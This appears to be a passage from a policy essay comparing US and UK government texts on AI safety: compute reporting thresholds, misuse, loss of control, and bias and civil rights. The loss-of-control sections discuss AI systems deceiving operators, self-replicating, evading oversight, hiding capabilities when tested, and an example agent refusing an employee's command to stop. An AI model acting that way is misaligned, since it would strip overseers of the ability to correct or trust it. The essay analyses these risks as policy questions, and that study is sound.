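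- for most models, more than 10²⁶ operations in training, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, with the machines in one data centre and joined by fast links.

Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model with a rule of thumb:

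operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

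This is a little over a third of the main threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. To exceed the threshold, the model would have needed about 42 trillion tokens of training text, or about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same amount of text.

The definition covers models far below the threshold. A model with 20 billion parameters is large enough for the definition, but training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. Even if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and so met every condition in section 3, the interim rule would not have required its developer to report anything.

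The biological threshold creates the opposite problem. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion units of DNA sequence, would just exceed 10²³ operations. But it would be too small to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires tens of billions of parameters, and DNA is arguably not "broad data". It is unclear whether the company would have had to report the model, because the reporting duty is for companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, while the threshold applies to "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences. The drafters probably wanted such models reported, since they would have had less reason to set this threshold a thousand times lower than the general one if they had cared only about very large models.

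At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would reach the biological threshold in under 17 minutes and 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. At 40 per cent of that speed, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days. The duty to report clusters also applied to individuals and to owners who were not training anything, so officials could learn where someone might train a large model before training began. An owner who split the machines between two data centres, each below the threshold, would not have had to report a cluster, but would still have had to report any large enough model it trained across both.

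Biden also told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity. For the time being, he applied the same figures, so the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have escaped the rules by spreading the training over smaller clusters.

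Models were likely to cross the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations soon. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold in about nine months. The Report also projected that, if trends continued, by the end of 2026 some models would take roughly 100 times as much computing power to train as the largest models of 2023. All of these models could stay below the threshold only if the largest model of 2023 had taken less than 10²⁴ operations, under 3 per cent of the total in the 400-billion-parameter example. Trump had revoked the order by then, so officials had little time to follow Biden's instruction to keep the thresholds up to date.

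### Computing power as a sign of danger

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls computing power "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates the risk. A small model trained on viral genomes might be more dangerous than a huge one trained on weather records. Biden's lower threshold for models trained on biological data addressed one such case, but there could be others.

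Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accepts that training compute is an imperfect measure but argues that it is the best available for a first filter. It correlates with capabilities and risks, officials can obtain it early in a model's development, and outsiders can verify it. Heim argues that regulators should use it to find models that deserve a closer look, then evaluate those models before deciding what precautions to require. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that a compute threshold should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Biden's order mostly used its threshold in this limited way, since a company that exceeded the threshold had to file reports but could continue training.

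That is a good answer to the complaint about harmless large models, whose developers lose only time on paperwork, but a weaker one for dangerous small models, because a model below the threshold never gets the closer review.

More of those models are likely to appear as training becomes more efficient. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 1.5 to 3 each year. At that rate, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the developer would no longer have to report the model.

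Developers are also relying less on the first, most expensive stage of training. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that improvements came increasingly from later training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Biden's threshold would presumably count the later training, but it could not count the computing a model does while in use.

Heim recommends that regulators update their thresholds and add other measures. Lowering the compute threshold would cover the more efficient models again, but it would also require more reports on harmless ones and would still miss the computing that happens after training. The Memorandum's benchmark test handles both problems better, since a model trained with little compute still counts as frontier AI if its scores are high. But officials can't score a model before it is trained, so they will probably still need to count operations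 if they want early warning.

### Welfare, policing and credit

The White House defined "artificial intelligence" broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes programs that flag welfare claims for fraud checks, predict burglaries or score loan applicants. But a program built from scratch for only one of these tasks is not a dual-use foundation model, a frontier model in the Memorandum's sense or general-purpose AI. The UK institute could examine such a program only by arguing that it has a high potential for harm.

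Biden's order does address such programs, but in its instructions on civil rights rather than those on safety. For example, it defines "crime forecasting" for use in the civil rights instructions. Section 4 affects the bank only by asking the Treasury for a report on how financial institutions should manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI. The loan program could therefore concern safety officials because hackers might attack it, but not because it refused the wrong people.

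None of the documents describes narrow systems as harmless. The signatories of the UK government's Declaration acknowledged significant risks from AI already in use in housing, employment and justice. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that narrow AI can lead to biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice, and it draws on evidence about narrow systems where useful. It concentrates on general-purpose AI because the risks are newer and less understood. That is a good reason for scientists deciding what to review, but a weaker one for a government deciding which harms to prevent, since people can suffer just as much from well-understood risks.

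Whether the Report covers a program also depends on a technical choice that the people affected may never learn about. If the welfare office replaces its old program with one built on a general-purpose model, the Report's definition covers the new program, though a claimant who wrongly loses her benefits would see no difference. Biden's Memorandum predicted this sort of change in national security work, where systems relying on a shared, multi-purpose AI might come to do many jobs better than "individual bespoke tools". If other offices make the same change, the exclusion of narrow AI will leave out fewer and fewer of the programs that make decisions about people.

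### Military and intelligence uses

In section 4.1 of the order, the White House told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming AI, "except for AI used as a component of a national security system". "National security system" is a statutory term that broadly means federal information systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The exception applies only to those guidelines. Biden left most of the rules for such systems to the Memorandum.

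Under the Memorandum, different bodies could evaluate the same model for different purposes. The US institute would test whether criminals or hostile states could use it to do harm. If the Department of Defense was considering using the model to analyse intelligence, the department would have to evaluate it for that use. The White House said that the institute's responsibilities "do not extend" to evaluating AI for the government's own national security use.

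Biden ordered a separate framework for those uses. It was to list prohibited activities and set minimum practices for "high-impact" ones, including testing, human oversight and measures against unlawful discrimination. Each agency also had to keep an annual inventory of its high-impact uses. But agencies were to have procedures for waiving requirements, to balance precautions against the need to use AI in critical missions.

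Accidents in such work would fit the Memorandum's definition of AI safety. Biden listed unintended risks to human life among the dangers of the government's use of AI, and warned that operators might not fully understand systems used in conflicts. The US safety institute nevertheless had no duty to examine those systems. There were practical reasons for this, since the institute led the unclassified tests and a military agency knows more about its own missions. But the agency would be judging a tool it wanted to use. Biden required agencies to include privacy, civil liberties and safety officials in their oversight, though those officials would still work for the agency.

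The British texts are less explicit about military AI. The Declaration does not mention it. In the founding paper, the UK government said that its institute would draw on defence and national security experts when assessing risks from advanced AI, but did not say whether the institute would evaluate systems for the armed forces.

The *International AI Safety Report* leaves out narrow AI systems, giving lethal autonomous weapons as an example and stating that other international forums cover "such topics". Read strictly, this excludes only narrow military AI. The Report covers general-purpose AI, but its scope statement does not settle whether that includes military uses, such as an army using a general-purpose chatbot to help choose targets. The scope statement in the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues does not mention military AI.

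## Misuse and loss of control

A single frontier model might help a hacker, give a biased answer or put a translator out of work, so an institute whose scope includes the model still has to choose which harms to look for. All six documents include misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses AI to cause. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that its human overseers can no longer effectively constrain. Misuse is easier to defend as a government concern because criminals and hostile states already exist, while experts disagree about whether loss of control will ever happen.

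### The summit's agenda

The UK government's guide to the Bletchley summit defines AI safety to include almost any harm from AI, but says the summit will focus on misuse and loss of control. Its examples of misuse are biological attacks, cyberattacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. It describes loss of control much more vaguely, as risks that might come from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", and gives no example.

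The officials justified this focus mainly by arguing that others were already working on the other risks. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that existing international processes and national policies were better suited to address them. They named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. This is a reasonable argument for a two-day meeting of about 100 people, but it depends on those other bodies doing the work, and the guide gives no evidence of what they had achieved. Many civil-society groups objected to the focus.

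The British government limited the agenda to two risks for one meeting, but its view of AI safety was broader. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the government's discussion paper of 25 October 2023 had three main risk areas: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. The institute's founding paper, published in November, put societal impacts back on the list of things to test.

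At the summit, participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", according to the UK government's Chair's Summary. They disagreed about which risks to prioritise, and some suggested that AI's wider effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. As host, the UK wrote both the agenda and the summary, so the summary is only moderate evidence that participants shared the UK's priorities.

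Misuse occurs when an AI system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm, while loss of control occurs when the system does something that its overseers don't want and can't prevent. Neither category covers a system that does what a law-abiding user wants but harms other people, as when the insurer in the earlier example dismisses two thousand clerks. Bias is harder to exclude by wording alone, because a hiring program that ranks women lower is plainly not "aligned with our values". It was off the agenda only because officials had expressly left it to others.

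### Weapons and cyberattacks

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, were "especially concerned" about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The Declaration names these fields but does not mention weapons. Such broad terms were probably easier for 28 countries, including China and the United States, to accept. The signatories were concerned about both misuse and problems of control, and thought that either might cause catastrophic harm.

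Biden's order is much more specific. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model gives examples of dangerous abilities. One is making it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. The emphasis on non-experts is sensible, because trained weapons scientists need less help from a model. But the list of examples is not exhaustive, so a model that mainly helped experts could also qualify.

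The order required less of companies than this definition might suggest. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of any tests it had carried out on certain subjects, including biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors and the discovery of software flaws. A company that had never tested for biological risks would have had no results on them to report. The interim list of subjects also left out chemical and nuclear weapons.

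Some of the order's measures against biological weapons dealt with the supply of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids rather than with AI developers. Biden's staff thought AI could substantially increase the risk of people misusing these materials, so the order required the White House science office to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen purchases and customers. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had to make their grant recipients buy from suppliers that followed the framework, and the Department of Homeland Security had to test how well the screening worked. Screening could stop a dangerous purchase whichever model the customer had used, including one too small for the reporting threshold. But suppliers with no federally funded customers had little reason to follow the framework.

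The order also treats the ability to find software flaws as both a danger and a defence. That ability could bring a model within the dual-use definition, but Biden also told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems. A test showing that a model is good at finding flaws therefore can't show on its own whether releasing it would do more harm than good, because that also depends on who gets access and how fast the owners of vulnerable software can repair it.

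In the founding paper, the UK government grouped misuse under "dual-use capabilities", a category that covers cybercrime, biological and chemical science, the acquisition of weapons, persuasion, and large-scale disinformation campaigns. The government wanted to know whether a model could "meaningfully lower barriers" for an attacker. The UK AI Safety Institute later planned to measure this through "human uplift" evaluations, which compare what someone can do using an advanced AI system with what they can do using existing tools such as internet search. Even an alarming answer adds little to the risk if a search engine would have found the same information.

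The Memorandum divides the testing between several agencies, partly according to which of them can handle secret information:

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | US institute | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | US institute | Joint plan and a pilot project in the Department of Energy |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
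| System autonomy | US institute | No agency named |

The White House gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could worsen cyber threats. The Department of Energy also had 120 days to try to develop its tests for nuclear risks, and 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model. It had to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, with changes that might make it more capable. All agencies had to share their results with the US institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

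Classified testing for biological and chemical weapons was less advanced. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the US institute had 210 days to produce a roadmap, although Biden had called for "a particular focus on biological weapons" a year earlier. The roadmap had to include safeguards to ensure that nobody, including other countries, misconstrued the tests as "offensive capability development".

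A model that helps someone build a nuclear weapon is unsafe under the Memorandum's definition, but the safety institute did not lead the tests for this capability.

The texts also differ on who might misuse AI. The summit guide and the order's request for test results on biological weapons both mention non-state actors. In the Memorandum, Biden warned that misuse could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" and facilitate human rights abuses, which implies that governments might misuse AI too. But the tests he required before release concentrated on weapons, cyber operations and autonomy, and he did not ask the institute to assess how useful a model would be to a government repressing its people. A classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI, so other agencies may have had instructions on that subject.

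### Disinformation and fake content

Officials found disinformation harder to classify than weapons. The UK government's summit guide calls misinformation a wider societal risk and leaves it to other processes, but the government gave disinformation as its first example of misuse in the founding paper.

Word choice may explain part of this. People commonly use "disinformation" for deliberate falsehoods and "misinformation" for false claims regardless of intent. On that usage, a foreign agency that floods a country with fake news stories is misusing AI, while a chatbot inventing a court case is not misuse. But the British texts define neither word, and the founding paper has similar overlaps elsewhere. It lists persuasion under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts, and counts the loss of public trust caused by realistic fakes as a societal harm.

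How the UK institute classified disinformation could affect its testing. If disinformation counted as a dual-use capability, staff would measure how well a model could help someone run a disinformation campaign. If it counted as a societal impact, they might also study usage data and incident reports after the model's release. The two approaches could give different answers, because the damage depends on whether people use a model for propaganda or rely on it for news, as well as on how persuasive it is. Even a mediocre model could do a lot of damage if millions of people got their news from it.

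The Declaration also addresses deceptive content and disinformation in two places. Its third paragraph, on the broad range of AI issues, notes the potential for "unforeseen risks" from AI that can manipulate content or generate deceptive content. The paragraph on frontier systems says they may "amplify" disinformation. Later in the text, the signatories encourage developers to prevent "misuse and issues of control, and the amplification of other risks". Disinformation seems to be one of these "other risks", since it is an old problem that AI makes worse.

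The order's opening paragraph lists disinformation among "societal harms", along with fraud, discrimination and bias. Yet the order covers synthetic content in section 4, on safety and security. Section 4.5 defines this as text, images, audio or video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, and does not mention disinformation. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report on ways to trace where content came from, label it and detect fakes. Guidance on these tools was to follow, and then rules for how federal agencies should label and authenticate their own content. The section does not require private companies to label anything.

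Such a label shows how someone made a picture or text, not whether it is true. A campaign could label an accurate AI-generated chart and publish a false article by a human writer without a label. Labelling still has an advantage for a government bound by the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials don't have to decide which political claims are true.

Labelling does much less for people whose faces appear in fake sexual images, since such an image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. The order also required the Secretary's report to cover ways of "preventing" generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Again, the order called for identifying methods and then issuing guidance, but it did not itself require companies to use those methods.

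By October 2024, the White House had made the detection and labelling of synthetic content a possible research topic for national security agencies. Its examples were misleading videos or images, including intimate ones, of "political or public figures". It covered private individuals elsewhere, when it told the US institute to write guidance on "societal risks, such as the misuse of models to harass or impersonate individuals". This wording made the same act both misuse and a societal risk, so any count of the attention a government paid to each category depends on how such cases are classified.

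### The wording on control

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The phrase is broad enough to cover both a superintelligent system that nobody can switch off and a customer-service chatbot that ignores its instructions. It also does not specify whose intent matters. A model that helps a terrorist is aligned with one human's intent, which is presumably why the Declaration lists misuse separately.

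The UK government described loss of control more clearly in the institute's founding paper, as a situation where human overseers are "no longer capable of effectively constraining the system's behaviour". The institute was to look for the ability to deceive operators, replicate without help, and adapt when people try to intervene. It might also track whether AI could help create more powerful AI, because that could lead to rapid advances. These abilities might contribute to a loss of control, but finding one would not show that control had been lost.

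The government also avoided presenting the danger as likely. Donelan wrote in her foreword that the existence of some risks was "more contentious and polarising" than that of others. When the institute launched, the government gave humanity losing control of AI completely as an example of "the most unlikely but extreme risk", according to PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'*.

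The White House order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This covers a model that hides its actions from its operators. It fits less well when a system acts too fast for anyone to follow, because that involves no deception. The wording also doesn't specify who does the evading. It might cover a person who used a model to hide a fraud from auditors, though the drafters more likely had the model itself in mind.

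The company reports had to include any test results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". This phrase also fits two dangers. A model might copy itself to other computers against its developer's wishes, or a criminal might deliberately release software that spreads by itself. Officials would want to know about the ability in either case.

The US institute's strategic vision of May 2024 referred to risks to human oversight or control. Five months later, the White House used the term "system autonomy" instead in the Memorandum. For the first tests, the US institute had to assess whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities.

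Autonomy differs from loss of control. An AI agent that books a week's travel without supervision is autonomous, but its owner can still cancel the trip. A hacker might also start an autonomous attack and remain able to stop it. Vagueness about this difference may still have been useful, because officials could test what a model does on its own without agreeing on whether it might one day escape human control. The UK's renamed AI Security Institute later combined misuse and loss of control in a similar way, defining risks from "autonomous systems" to include misuse that escalates out of control.

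The word "existential" does not appear in the order's definitions or safety section, or in the Memorandum's instructions on testing. The Declaration refers to "catastrophic" harm. Donelan used "existential" in the founding paper, but only in the phrase "existential upsides of AI". A government could therefore order tests for deception or self-replication without endorsing the view that AI might wipe out humanity.

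| Document | Weapons and cyberattacks | Disinformation and fake content | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit guide | Biological and cyber attacks; dangerous technologies | Misinformation left to other processes | Systems not aligned with "our values and intentions" |
| Bletchley Declaration | Risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity | A risk that frontier AI may amplify; deceptive content listed separately | "Alignment with human intent" |
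| UK founding paper | Biological and chemical science; weapons acquisition; cybercrime | Disinformation as misuse; loss of trust as a societal harm | Overseers unable to constrain a system |
| Executive Order 14110 | Four types of weapon; automated cyberattacks | Disinformation as a societal harm; labelling under safety | Evading oversight by deception; self-replication |
| Memorandum | The same weapons, with testing divided between agencies | A research topic; impersonation as a societal risk | "System autonomy" |

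All of these texts concentrate on systems that act against their overseers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an earlier version of the research agenda described above, includes the possibility that people passively cede control. For example, a government might gradually hand its budget decisions to AI until no official understands them well enough to take them back. This could happen without the system deceiving anyone or copying itself. The UK's wording might cover this case, since the overseers could no longer constrain the system, but the institute's planned tests of AI abilities would not detect it.

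Definitions also differ on how complete the loss of control has to be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the Report's definition with one from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's definition concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Report's definition requires a system to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The agent in the earlier example blocks an employee's command to stop sorting files. If the employee can still unplug the computer, the case could fall under the EU's definition but not the Report's. Two experts who expect the same events could therefore give very different odds of a loss of control.

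### What the scientists reported

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of May 2024 calls the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". Some researchers argued that there had been little progress towards the kinds of systems that others feared. The report notes that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The statement did not expressly mention loss of control, so a signatory might have been thinking of another risk, such as engineered pandemics. The report also warns that expert opinion could not replace research, of which there was little.

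In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* set out the disagreement more exactly. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. Some took seriously the possibility that humanity could be marginalised or go extinct. The experts disagreed about the next several years, but the Report, as quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, found "broad consensus" that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk.

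According to the Report, the commonly discussed loss-of-control scenarios have two requirements. A future system would need abilities that let it undermine human control, and it would have to use them, either because somebody designed it to or because of a technical fault. An expert can accept that such abilities are coming and still doubt that a system would use them. Researchers had observed "modest advancement" towards these abilities since the previous May.

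In the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight, which made their capabilities harder to evaluate. The advances since January 2025 made the abilities required for loss of control less speculative, but they still reported great disagreement about its likelihood. They traced this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. They also dropped "hypothetical future" from the opening definition of loss of control, and replaced "no clear path" to regaining control with "extremely costly or impossible". The new wording is clearer, although "extremely costly" is still open to interpretation.

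Some of the disagreement may come from how experts picture AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two outlooks, "AI as an uncontrollable agent" and "AI as a controllable tool". Experts who had never heard of certain ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence (the argument that agents would seek power whatever their goals), tended to be less worried about catastrophe. The paper suggests that some scepticism may reflect unfamiliarity with the research. It could equally be that people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to read about it, so the correlation is weak evidence that the sceptics are wrong.

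### Should governments include a contested risk?

The argument from severity is that a small chance of an enormous harm can matter as much as a certain but smaller one. If an official thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a system will escape control and kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is a thousand. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance. If it is really one in a million, the expected number is one, and the official would probably save more lives by improving hospital software. The severity of the harm is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it can't alone determine how much money to spend on it.

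The argument for early warning depends less on the exact odds of losing control. If people have no way to regain control of a system, proof of the danger would come too late to use. On this view, the lack of evidence is a reason to run tests. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that managing the risk could require substantial preparation in advance. The UK government hoped that its institute's evaluations would act as "an early warning system", and Donelan wanted the institute to move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical". In the order, the White House told the Department of Energy to build tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of existing capabilities, though for weapons and infrastructure threats.

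*Findings & Recommendations* (2024), by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), contains much of the case on the other side. The committee advised the president, and its members included a Google executive, a co-founder of Anthropic and an official of the AFL-CIO trade union federation. After hearing two panels of experts in March 2024, it concluded that the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative". It cited two of the speakers for this finding, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, so the finding is not a survey of the field. The finding was also based on the evidence of early 2024, and models have become considerably more capable since.

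NAIAC also warned against "over-indexing on any one dimension of risk", and recommended that the US institute study the failures of simpler automated systems and AI's effects on society as well. It cited a finding that 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, not how people used it or how it affected society. This suggests that research already favoured testing capability, but it doesn't show that concern about loss of control was the cause, because tests for cyberattacks and ordinary tests of skill also measure capability.

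NAIAC still counted preparing for potential dangers as part of AI safety, and it included long-term risks in its list of subjects for the US institute. It objected to the priority given to catastrophic risks. That objection applies more strongly to the Bletchley agenda, where loss of control was one of two items, than to the UK institute's list, which also included bias and privacy.

How much attention loss of control takes from present harms depends partly on what else an institute tests. An institute that already checks whether a model can find software flaws or carry out an attack unaided has much of what it needs to study loss of control, since a model might need the same skills to escape its overseers. Adding tests for deception would then cost relatively little. The objection that this work neglects present harms is stronger if officials hire a separate team for a remote scenario and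 cancel work on biased medical software to pay for it. On the whole, it seems reasonable to include loss of control in a testing programme, because the tests are useful even to someone who worries only about criminals. There is a much weaker case for giving it priority for funding or ministers' time without better evidence of how likely it is.

The early-warning argument depends on reliable evaluations. The UK government admitted in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that evaluation had become harder. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety, and evaluations would be least reliable for the models that officials most need to understand.

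## Bias, discrimination and civil rights

Few officials in 2023 doubted that AI could discriminate. The Bletchley Declaration called fairness and the mitigation of bias "critically important", and Biden wrote in his executive order that AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. Governments and their critics disagreed over whether AI safety officials or the people who already enforced civil rights law should deal with the problem.

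### The argument in London

Speaking at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats, then described harms that people were already suffering (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Her examples were an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each of these was not "existential" for the person concerned. She said that "to define AI safety", governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

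The remark was deliberate. A White House briefing note for reporters (The American Presidency Project, 2023) lists "Defining AI Safety" first among the speech's goals and includes bias and discrimination among the harms "already happening".

Harris used "existential" both for threats to a person's life as they know it and for threats to humanity's survival. A wrongful conviction can ruin a man's life without threatening humanity, so her examples don't show that the two kinds of risk are equally large. But they don't need to be equally large for the definition of AI safety to include harm to individuals. Regulators of cars and medicines treat a single death as a safety failure.

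Harris's definition of AI safety was broader than the one implied by the layout of the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier, which puts police surveillance under civil rights rather than safety. In the same speech, she announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would create standards for testing "the safety of AI models for public use", but she did not say whether it would test for bias.

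More than 100 civil-society organisations had already complained about the summit's focus in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, on 30 October. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights, organised the letter. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the signatories thought the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. In the letter, as quoted by UNI Global Union, they called the summit "a closed-door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, while millions of people felt the harms of AI "in the here and now". In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the TUC gave the example of employment, saying that AI was already making decisions about "how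 we're hired and who gets fired".

The signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda, and Sunak could have changed one without the other. For example, he could have invited more trade unionists to Bletchley and still kept the discussion on rogue AI rather than hiring software. In defence of the guest list, the government could cite the civil-society representatives among the summit's 100 or so participants, a ministerial roundtable and a series of workshops before the summit. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* describes the civil-society presence as "very few selected representatives".

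ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, also wanted the British government to roll back mass surveillance systems in the UK. Testing at a safety institute would not have met that demand, which required the government to change its own use of the technology.

### The British reply

The UK government's guide to the summit comes closest to a reply, although it does not mention the letter. The government left bias to other international and domestic processes and called the summit's narrower focus "complementary and not duplicative". Whether that answers the critics depends on the powers and money those processes had.

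The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI could make recommendations but not enforce them. The guide welcomed work by international partners on "appropriate voluntary measures", which companies could ignore. The Council of Europe was negotiating a binding treaty on AI and human rights, which did not open for signature until September 2024.

The British government's white paper on AI regulation, published in March 2023, asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles, including fairness, but did not at first legally require them to do so. Britain's equality law gave firmer protection because it already banned discrimination by employers and landlords, whether or not they used software. A woman rejected by a biased hiring program could sue if she found out about the program and could show what it had done, but most job applicants never learn why they were turned down.

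The guide gives no budget for this work. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, a tenth of its initial investment in the taskforce that became the safety institute. The comparison is rough because the regulators also had their ordinary budgets, and the £10 million was for AI in general rather than for bias. The government was right that other bodies were responsible for discrimination, but if it also meant that they were well equipped to find it in AI systems, that claim is much less convincing.

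### Civil rights in the executive order

Biden's executive order left discrimination out of its safety principle but included it in the definition of red-teaming, one of the main tools for applying that principle. The definition gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as its first example of what testers might find. So a company whose testers tried to make its chatbot produce racist answers was doing AI red-teaming under the order.

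Under the interim reporting rules, companies did not have to tell the government about discriminatory answers from their models, because discrimination was not on the rules' list of subjects. Once NIST issued its guidance, companies would have to report results from "relevant" red-teaming based on it. NIST could therefore have brought discrimination into the reports by covering it in the guidance, but only for the very large models subject to the reporting duty.

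Biden put most of his instructions on discrimination in section 7 of his executive order on AI. He told the Attorney General to have the heads of the federal civil rights offices meet within 90 days to discuss how to use their powers against discrimination by automated systems. The Attorney General also had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting and prison management. The report had to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate, and recommend limits on its use.

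Other instructions covered public benefits and the private economy. The Secretary of Agriculture had to issue guidance to state and local officials on when people could appeal automated benefits decisions to a human reviewer. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan that promoted regular checks for "unjust denials". The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI. Biden could only encourage housing and consumer finance regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias.

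The safety section required companies to file reports, which makes it look stronger than the civil rights provisions, but it set no standard that a model had to meet. A developer could report alarming results about biological weapons and release the model anyway, whereas an employer whose hiring program broke discrimination law could lose in court. The civil rights offices had laws they could enforce but too little information about the software.

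In medicine, bias can also be a safety problem. Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer has learned mostly from pictures of pale skin and misses a tumour on a patient with dark skin. The patient has been treated unequally and physically harmed, so even an engineer who counts only damage to health would call the program unsafe. This is probably why Biden included bias in the "AI safety program" for hospitals in section 8. The Department of Health and Human Services was to work with Patient Safety Organizations, voluntary bodies that study medical errors, to set up a central record of harmful incidents and draw informal guidance from it.

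### Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI

Biden's staff drew the line between safety and rights most precisely for the government's own use of AI. In section 10 of the order, he told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, to set minimum practices for uses that affect people's "rights or safety". OMB published a draft on the day of Harris's speech. Its director, Shalanda Young, issued the final memo, known as M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined two classes of AI:

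- **Safety-impacting AI** produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets.
- **Rights-impacting AI** serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, their equal opportunities, or their access to critical government services.

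"Safety" is broad here. Well-being includes mental health and freedom from harassment, infrastructure includes voting systems, and strategic assets include classified information. But discrimination belongs to the other class.

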